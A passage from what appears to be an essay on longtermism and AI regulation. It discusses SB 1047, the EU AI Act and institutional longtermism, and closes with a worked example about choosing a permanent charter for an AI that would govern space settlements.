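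An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered near-term harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Thorstad describes the bill as largely a response to hypothesised existential risks, which may be a fair account of why some supporters wanted it. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on the developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. A legislator could support any of these measures without believing that AI will spread beyond Earth.

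People with very different views of the far future can therefore support the same law. Someone who expects an AI to rule the galaxy and someone who expects only worse cyberattacks both have reasons to want incident reports. They would disagree about how much money to spend and how much freedom to give up, because a longtermist may think a small reduction in the chance of permanent disaster justifies almost any sacrifice.

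Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Institutions seem better placed to make a lasting difference, since a constitution can outlive everyone who wrote it. A mistaken prediction could also do the most lasting damage in institutions, if legislators protected it from later correction.

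Predictions about cosmic timescales would matter more for choices that nobody has to make yet. Suppose a government had to choose between two permanent charters for an AI that would control its settlements in space, and the charters' effects would differ only after the first 200 years. If each charter had a 5% chance per year of breaking down, the chosen one would have only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting that long, and the government could reasonably pick either. If the chance of breakdown were 1 in a billion per year, the choice might determine what happened across a galaxy for hundreds of millions of years. The government could rely less on the forecast by letting later generations amend the charter, but they might replace a good charter with a bad one.
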